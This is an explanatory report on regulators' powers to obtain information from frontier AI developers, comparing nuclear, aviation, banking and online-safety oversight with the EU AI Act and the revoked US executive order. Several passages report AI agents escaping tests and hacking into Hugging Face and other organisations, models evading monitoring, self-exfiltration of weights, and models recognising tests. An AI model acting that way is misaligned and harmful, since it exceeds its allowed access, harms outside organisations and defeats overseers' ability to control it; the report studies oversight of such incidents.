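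Nuclear reporting rules list in some detail the events a plant must report, so its manager has less room to decide that something was too minor to mention. Such a list is harder to write for AI because developers are still finding out how their models fail, while engineers know how a reactor is supposed to behave and can describe departures from that. Officials would need to revise a list for AI often. They would also need to include some broad entries, such as any attempt by a model to disable its monitoring, which would give developers back some discretion over what to report.

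The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes that people would rather hide. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

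The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA soon arranged for NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports instead. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported to NASA what went wrong, and its analysts may phone them for more details. The analysts then remove anything that could identify the person, and publish warnings and a searchable database.

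The reporter gets limited immunity in return. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it. But it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, they filed a report within 10 days, and they had no FAA violation in the previous five years.

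NASA has received more than two million reports this way. They can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because some people report much more readily than others. The FAA also can't ask an anonymous reporter for more details or make an airline fix the aircraft in question. The scheme therefore supplements the FAA's compulsory powers. A similar scheme for AI might address the worry that legal duties will discourage companies from looking for problems. Staff could report near misses to a body that doesn't punish anyone, while the regulator kept its powers over serious incidents.

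### Checking what companies say

Officials can start by checking a company's answers against other evidence. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* describes how the regulator scrutinises companies' safety measures using its compulsory powers, its own research, and intelligence from charities, journalists and police. This works for social media because outsiders can see what happens on a public website. It would work less well for AI systems that developers use only internally.

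When a regulator lacks the time or expertise to check something itself, it can require a skilled-person report, which an outside expert writes and the company usually pays for. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the process starts when the FCA decides it needs an independent view of something at a firm. The FCA sets the scope of the review. Then either the FCA appoints the expert or the firm does so with the FCA's approval. The expert investigates and reports to the FCA.

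The FCA commissioned 31 such reviews in 2025/26, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. Twelve were about financial crime and one was about technology. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each, which is a lot for a small firm but very little for a frontier developer. The power lets the regulator get expensive expertise without a larger budget.

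Firms appointed the expert themselves in 26 of the 31 cases, which creates a conflict of interest, because an expert who hopes for more work from a firm may hesitate to embarrass it. The regulator reduces this problem by controlling the scope of the review and the choice of expert, and it would presumably stop approving an expert whose reports glossed over problems. But 11 expert firms carried out all 31 reviews, so the regulator can't be very selective.

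Ofcom's version, in section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, is narrower. Ofcom can use it only to investigate a possible breach or, where a company may be at risk of one, to understand that risk. If an AI law copied this wording, officials could not commission a report on a danger that no rule yet covered. The section's duty to help the expert is worth copying, though. It applies to the company's current and former workers, its relevant contractors and other internet companies, and a reviewer of an AI developer would want to talk to people who had left its safety team.

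Once Ofcom has opened an investigation into a suspected breach, section 106 also lets it require current and former officers and employees to attend interviews, even if they live abroad. Ofcom expects to use interviews when written records are limited or when it wants to find the root cause of a failure. Interviews could be very useful in AI, where a safety team's objections to a release may never be recorded in a document that a notice would cover. But an employee may know only one part of a large project, and someone who still works for the company has reasons to be careful about what they say. Section 106 also can't help with risks that officials are just beginning to notice, because Ofcom must open an investigation first.

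In the most serious cases, Ofcom can enter business premises, inspect equipment, copy documents and require people there to explain them. It must give the occupier at least seven days' notice unless it has a warrant, which it can ask a magistrate for in some circumstances. Seven days is long enough for a dishonest company to remove evidence. Ofcom does not expect to enter premises often and will generally try its other powers first. Inspection is less useful for software than for factories. An inspector at a developer's London office might find only staff and laptops if the model runs in a data centre in Texas.

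### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and has long kept at least two at each site. The operator must give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. The operator's staff are not allowed to announce that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors attend meetings, read the logs and walk around the plant, so they learn what normal operation looks like and can ask about anything unusual on the same day. A visiting inspector, by contrast, sees a company on one day, perhaps after a week's warning. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, to reduce the risk that they come to see things as the operator does.

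Federal supervisors also assign permanent teams to large American banks, and some examiners work inside the banks. The law lets examiners of national banks investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath.

Inspectors can miss a serious problem even when they are on site. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, while the NRC had inspectors at the plant. In 2001 the NRC had asked Davis-Besse and the operators of similar reactors about cracks in that part of the vessel, and Davis-Besse's answers about its past inspections were misleading. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries convicted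 two former employees.

The inspectors had excellent access but could not inspect everything, so the NRC relied on the operator's account of an area it had not examined closely. An inspector at an AI company would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the logs of AI agents' work could run to millions of pages. The inspector would need software to search them, and might well have to depend on the developer's own tools.

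### Making a named person answer for the company

Davis-Besse's managers and engineers faced prosecution under general criminal law, years after the event. Under section 103 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can use an information notice to make a company name, in advance, a senior manager responsible for ensuring that it complies with the notice. The company must tell this manager about the notice and the consequences they could personally face if the company doesn't comply.

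If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the notice, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this, section 110 makes the manager guilty as well. The penalty is a fine, but the maximum rises to two years in prison if the company knowingly or recklessly gave false information, destroyed required information, or encrypted it to keep Ofcom from reading it.

A manager commits the offence by failing to take reasonable steps to stop the company from lying, even if someone else told the lie. A manager who signs an answer without asking how staff produced it therefore risks committing the offence. This gives someone with authority a reason to check the answer before the company sends it. A manager who did not know that the company had named them has a defence.

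The Act's penalty for a false answer in an interview is lighter. Section 113 provides only for a fine, although prosecutors might be able to use older laws on false statements. Under section 120, prosecutors generally can't use a person's compelled answer as evidence against that person, except in a case about false statements or if the person later contradicts the answer in court. Employees can therefore admit mistakes with less fear that the admission will be used to convict them.

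Parliament has since extended personal liability. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes individuals criminally liable for failing to comply with certain Ofcom decisions about intimate images. It is hard to tell whether the threat of personal liability makes companies' answers more accurate. Ofcom decides case by case whether to make a company name a manager, considering the company's compliance record and the burden on the manager.

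Criminal penalties for false answers would suit some questions about AI better than others. A manager can reasonably swear to which test the company ran, on which version of a model, with what budget, and what the score was. But experts may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any answer to that question was false. Threatening prison over such questions would mostly produce cautious answers drafted by lawyers.

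### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can have plenty of accurate information and still fail to prevent a disaster. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, collapsed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's role.

The bank's weakness was known. It had grown from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

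When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of problems that a bank must fix. According to Barr's review, that was about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners saw weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for this risk when the bank collapsed.

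The review gives several reasons for the delay. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and its growth moved it to a different supervisory team, which took time to get started. Supervisory staff also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Meanwhile, when the bank's own models showed too much risk, it changed their assumptions.

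The review is the Fed's account of itself, and Barr had his own views on regulation. He blamed looser rules his predecessors had introduced, while critics thought the supervisors had enough authority under the existing rules and didn't use it. Both explanations are compatible with the main point that more information would probably not have saved the bank. The supervisors needed to decide sooner that what they already knew was serious enough to act on.

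A safety institute could easily make the same mistake, particularly if it had no power to act and had to persuade someone else to. Deciding in advance how officials must respond to certain information would partly address this. For example, if officials received a report that a model had evaded its monitoring, a law could require them to reply in writing within two weeks and say what they planned to do. Such a rule would not improve their judgement, but it would make it harder for them to leave a problem open for two years.

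### What carries over to AI

Bank supervisors had ratios that everyone understood, even if they acted on them too late. AI has few agreed measurements, and two developers' scores on a cyber test may not be comparable. A quarterly form modelled on the banks' would therefore at first produce figures that looked more precise than they were. Ofcom's power to set the terms of a test and supply the data is more promising, because a government could give every developer the same test. But developers could train their models on a test they had seen, so officials would need to keep some of the tasks secret and replace them regularly.

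The speed of AI development is a problem for instruments that officials start from scratch each time. A resident inspector knows a reactor that may run for 40 years or more, but a frontier developer may replace its leading model within months. By the time an outside expert has agreed terms, learned the systems and written a report, the company may have stopped using the model. Reviews of things that change more slowly, such as building security or the process for approving a release, would stay useful for longer. Section 102 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also lets Ofcom require information "at specified intervals", so officials can get a series of reports without drafting a new notice each time. Event reports suit AI's pace even better because they arrive when something happens.

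There are also very few frontier developers, which makes it harder to tell what is normal. A supervisor with hundreds of banks can spot an unusual one far more easily than an institute with five developers can. Having so few developers also makes it harder to provide the anonymity that aviation reporting depends on. When NASA removes an airline's name from a report, the report could still describe any of thousands of flights. If an AI report describes an unusual failure in a new kind of model, people in the industry may guess the company, and the company may guess which employee wrote it. An AI reporting system would probably have to keep many of its reports private and publish only the general lessons.

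On the other hand, having so few companies makes close supervision affordable. At the FCA's average cost, annual skilled-person reviews of five developers would cost about £12.5 million a year in total, which the developers would pay. Placing two resident inspectors at each developer would mean hiring ten people. It would probably be harder to find ten people who understand frontier models and would work as inspectors on a government salary than to pay them. Outside reviewers would also be scarce, and many of the people who know the field best have worked for the developers or depend on them for access to models.

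## What can the European Union demand from AI developers?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make AI developers answer questions and give it access to their models, which Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do. The power comes from the AI Act, a law the EU adopted in 2024, and the Commission uses it through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Developers' duties had already applied for a year, but until August the AI Office could only engage with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

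The Act calls developers "providers" and sorts their general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, into two tiers. In practice, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. The upper tier is for models that pose systemic risk, which roughly means that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Both figures appear in the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, which notes that the higher one is under review. Most of the information a safety institute would want comes from duties that apply only to the upper tier.

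Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

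### What developers must keep ready and report

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on each model, but they only have to give it to the AI Office when asked. The documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model, where the data came from and how much computing power the training used. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

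A company must also provide some information without being asked if its model poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can learn about a model while the company is still training it. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

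The Act doesn't put a number of days on that phrase, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The code, which independent experts drafted in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

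| Type of serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Nuclear operators follow a similar two-stage process, although American reactor operators have hours, not days, to make their first report.

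The code also requires signatories to give the AI Office their safety framework, which sets out how they manage systemic risk, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February 2026, a six-month-old report would understate the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete by a factor of about 2.4. New models get their own reports, so this gap matters most when a company improves a model internally for months before releasing it.

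The duty to report incidents has two weaknesses. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so most near misses fall outside the definition. And the code's deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't watch its agents closely may have nothing to report. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

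### Requests for information

If the reports leave questions open, the Commission can request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation the company already has to keep, or for anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

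Officials usually talk to the company first. The Act allows a "structured dialogue" before a request, and a page on the European Commission's AI Act service desk describes informal technical discussions as the "first tool of choice". A company that cooperates at that stage may never receive a formal request.

The Commission can request information to assess compliance without suspecting a breach. It can justify a wider range of questions about models with systemic risk, because their providers have a broad duty to assess and mitigate that risk. For example, it could ask such a company how much of its AI research it has automated, and argue that the answer shows whether the company has assessed the danger properly. The Commission would find it harder to justify the same question to a company whose model was below the systemic-risk threshold. It has no power as general as Ofcom's power to demand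 information purely for research.

Article 91 also applies only to providers. Officials cannot use it to question the cloud company that rented out the computing power, an outside testing firm or an engineer who resigned from the safety team. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool through which former staff could volunteer some of what they know.

### Where systemic risk itself is enough

The Act has a separate route for dangers that officials cannot yet connect to a breach. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Commission can then use its powers to assess the matter. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work, which includes warning about systemic risks.

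The AI Office can also evaluate the model under Article 92. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need their consent. It can evaluate a model to check compliance if the developer's answers to a request for information were insufficient. If the model has systemic risk, the office can also evaluate it "to investigate systemic risks at Union level", particularly after an alert from the panel, without requesting information first.

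| Power | Operative test | Is systemic risk enough without a link to compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | "Necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | No, unless the scientific panel needs the information |
| Alert from the panel (Article 90) | "Concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | Yes |
| Evaluation for compliance (Article 92) | The information from Article 91 is insufficient | No |
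| Evaluation for risk (Article 92) | "To investigate systemic risks at Union level" | Yes |
| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | "Serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" after an evaluation | Yes |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement or failure to cooperate | No |

This division is sensible because scientists start any open-ended search for danger, and the official who conducts it can test the model as well as read about it. But the Commission then depends on the panel for early questions about new risks. The panel's members would have to notice a danger from outside, or from what the AI Office shares with them, before they could give good reasons for asking.

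### What access to a model means

The Act lets the Commission request access through an API, the interface that lets software send a model queries, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording does not make clear how deep the access must go. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, settles much of that question. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model. It can extend to every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

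The Commission can therefore ask for what researchers call white-box access, if this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. That would let evaluators look for internal signs that a model recognises a test. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. These presumably include safeguards that hide what a model can do and limits on the number of queries. AISI has to negotiate for both the access and the removal of constraints.

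The Commission can require a developer to switch off logs of what evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. With those logs, a developer could learn which questions officials ask and train its next model on them. However, the developer may also want a record in case something goes wrong while outsiders have access to its weights.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It may appoint members of the scientific panel directly or draw on a standing list. It must consider experts' financial and personal ties to developers, including any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise because fully independent experts are scarce. Experts must protect what they see under Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, and the company can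 object to an expert's appointment.

None of this requires a company to obtain a licence before releasing a model. The Commission may learn from a notification that a powerful model is coming, but the company doesn't have to wait for officials to test it.

### Can the Commission test a model itself?

In May 2026 the Commission was still relying on developers to offer access to their models, much as Britain does. Sharecast News (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, and that talks with Anthropic about Mythos were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings. The Commission now has the right to demand access, but it also needs people and equipment to use that access.

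The European Commission has begun to assemble technical expertise and testing facilities. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission has also invited companies to bid for technical AI safety contracts, including one for evaluating AI agents. In September it was building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models, according to the German trade news site etailment, which cited a report by Heise.

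It is hard to judge from these announcements how much the Commission could test today. AISI has published results on leading models, and the Commission has yet to show comparable work of its own. In November, an open letter from three research and advocacy groups called on EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the letter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports the groups' argument that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and this is a fair description for now.

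### Orders and fines

An evaluation may show that a model is dangerous even if its developer broke no rule. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce the risk if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also require the company to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding instead.

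In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalling AI models when a journalist asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents. He said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it would achieve much less for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

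The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But the July regulation requires an apparent infringement as well as an urgent risk of serious damage. If a model was plainly dangerous but its developer had broken no rule, the Commission would have to take the slower route of an evaluation and a measure under Article 93. That may rarely matter, since the developer of such a model has probably failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risk, but officials would need to make that case quickly.

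The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, withholds access to a model or disobeys a measure. The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

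This is more than €15 million, so €600 million is the maximum. The fixed amount is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Frontier developers' revenues have been growing fast, so a maximum based on last year's turnover may be small relative to a company's revenue by the time it pays.

A company can therefore be fined as much for refusing to answer as for the breach it wanted to hide. This is a good rule, because otherwise a company with something serious to hide would be better off saying nothing. But Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only when explaining how to set amounts, and it sets no daily rate. A company that chose to pay one large fine and stay silent would face less pressure to answer over time than it would under a daily penalty.

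Fines also take time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with protections for other firms' secrets. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

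### What the Omnibus added

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The law was published in the Official Journal as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new powers applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

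These include on-site inspections and interviews under a new Article 75a, but they concern AI systems, not the models themselves. A model is the trained software, and a system is the product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The AI Office is now solely responsible for systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. During an inspection, officials can enter a provider's premises and interview people about the subject of the investigation, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles.

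Some AI systems remain under other authorities even if the provider of the system also made the model it is built on. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for AI in regulated products, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and courts, among others.

The boundary may be less clear in practice than in law. An official inspecting a chatbot's safeguards will often need to ask how the company trained the model, and the same engineers may have worked on both. But the inspection has to concern the system. An official who wanted to know how a developer uses an unreleased model in its own research would have no product to inspect, and would have to rely on Articles 91 and 92. The new inspections are therefore least likely to reach this internal use, which is the part of a frontier developer's work that outsiders know least about.

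### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers over model providers in late August 2026. In one set of requests, it asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with the testers' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The other set covered copyright and the training data summaries that providers must publish.

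The AI Office most likely sent its first requests for information on 24 August, but the Commission has not publicly confirmed the day. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and deals with the recipients, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It was also the Monday of the week in which Virkkunen said the requests had gone out, in a 26 August interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late because it falls after that interview. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

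Sources disagree about which questions went to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed that this many companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq give that number only for the copyright questions. Mätzler describes extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The safety questions therefore probably went to a smaller group, whose size the Commission has not published.

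The documents' title caused more confusion. Mätzler reports that the Commission called them a "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the Omnibus makes the same distinction between simple and binding requests for AI systems. But these requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 expressly allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Companies therefore had to reply despite the title. The Commission would probably not fine a company at once. According to Euractiv, an unanswered request leads to a second one, and only then to a possible fine.

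Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. By then the office had more urgent questions, because OpenAI had acknowledged in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, during a security test. Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission before the news became public.

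So the reporting duty worked to some extent, but the reports left gaps. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked what the companies had changed as a result and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, dates the Commission's approach to the companies to October, so the Commission may have contacted them more than once.

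Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Three months after the first requests, the Commission had announced no evaluation, order or fine.

Any proceedings will probably depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official accepted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

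On that reading, the Commission's powers over an unreleased model would begin only once its containment had failed, which is too late to prevent the failure. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested something similar, saying that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But this duty is easiest to enforce once a model is on the market. If a company uses a model only for its own work and never offers it to anyone in the EU, the Commission may struggle to show that the duty ever began. One of the Act's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, excludes some purely internal uses of a model but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. No court has yet decided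 how broadly that applies.

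## What can the US federal government demand?

Most frontier developers are American, so the federal government would have less trouble enforcing a demand against them than the European Commission does. But no federal law specifically requires them to report on the models they build. The government has tried to impose such a requirement once, through an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

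### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are large, general models that are good at tasks that seriously threaten security, or would be after easy modification. The companies had to report three things on an ongoing basis:

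- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were kept secure
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies had nothing to report on a danger they had not tested for.

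The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. Officials could therefore compare a developer's account of its training with information from the cluster's owner. The EU's requests for information may not reach these owners.

The order set provisional thresholds, and the Commerce Department proposed some changes to them in 2024:

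| Threshold | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations per second | The same |
| Network linking the machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
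| Location of the machines | One data centre | No such limit |

The thresholds for training runs and clusters fit together. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the training threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the same training run would take about 29 days, so the order covered roughly any cluster that could train a reportable model within a month.

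### The survey and its replies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024).

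The public knows almost nothing about the replies. The department's proposal for a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, mentions companies that completed the survey, but not how many did or what they disclosed. The law behind the survey forbids officials from publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

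The proposal estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The replies therefore probably contained more about plans, security and computing clusters than about finished models that met the threshold. Confidentiality may have made companies more willing to answer fully, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the answers were useful.

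### The proposed quarterly rule

The proposed rule would have required a company to email BIS each quarter if it had a covered training run or cluster under way, or planned one within six months. BIS would then have sent it questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fill in an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company with no further activity would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

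BIS had to ask about the order's three subjects, but it could also ask about anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. Officials could therefore have asked about an unusual trend without suspecting an offence.

The rule did not mention incidents or internal deployment, so the government would have depended on officials thinking to ask about them. A discovery made in late May could also have gone unreported for almost three months, because a company that answered April's questions in mid-May might not have had to answer new ones until mid-August.

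BIS estimated that the reports would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two or three people. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, to using computing thresholds to select companies. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, since an efficiently trained model can outperform one trained with more of it. But a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts, when it has no test results to report.

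The Commerce Department never finalised the rule. Trump revoked the executive order on which it was based through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

### Does the Defense Production Act support such reporting?

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help the government secure supplies from private industry. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but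 the prison term might worry its managers.

These powers are broad, but they have to serve the Act's purposes. Commerce argued in its proposal that AI reporting serves them. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and more capable models could improve their products. According to Commerce, the government therefore needs to know who is building such models, in case it has to encourage production. It also needs test results, because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents, and security details, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It needs to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry can prepare for adversaries who use them.

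Most of this argument concerns models as products that defence suppliers may need, like the chips in a survey of chipmakers. The last part concerns the model as a threat, which is less closely connected to industrial production. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, traces the wider order to worries such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, which have even less to do with defence production, but companies did not have to report on either under section 4.2.

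Bullock and colleagues, of the Institute for Law & AI, consider two popular objections legally dubious: that the Act is about production and not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. They are more troubled by how unusual the order was, because it imposed an indefinite duty to report, while BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys. Before 2024, its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. In 1992 President George H.W. Bush remarked that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark does not bind courts, but it suggests that concern about overreach predates the order.

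Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, read the Act more narrowly. They describe the part containing section 705 as a collection of provisions for administering the Act and think its usual purpose is to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model to the government "does not fit neatly" into any of the Act's powers.

Their objection is strongest against compulsory testing, which Biden's order did not require. The January 2024 survey is much easier to defend, because asking companies what they are building and how well it works is close to an ordinary industry study. The quarterly rule falls in between. No company had sued when Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later, before any court had settled the question.

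### Is the Act still in force?

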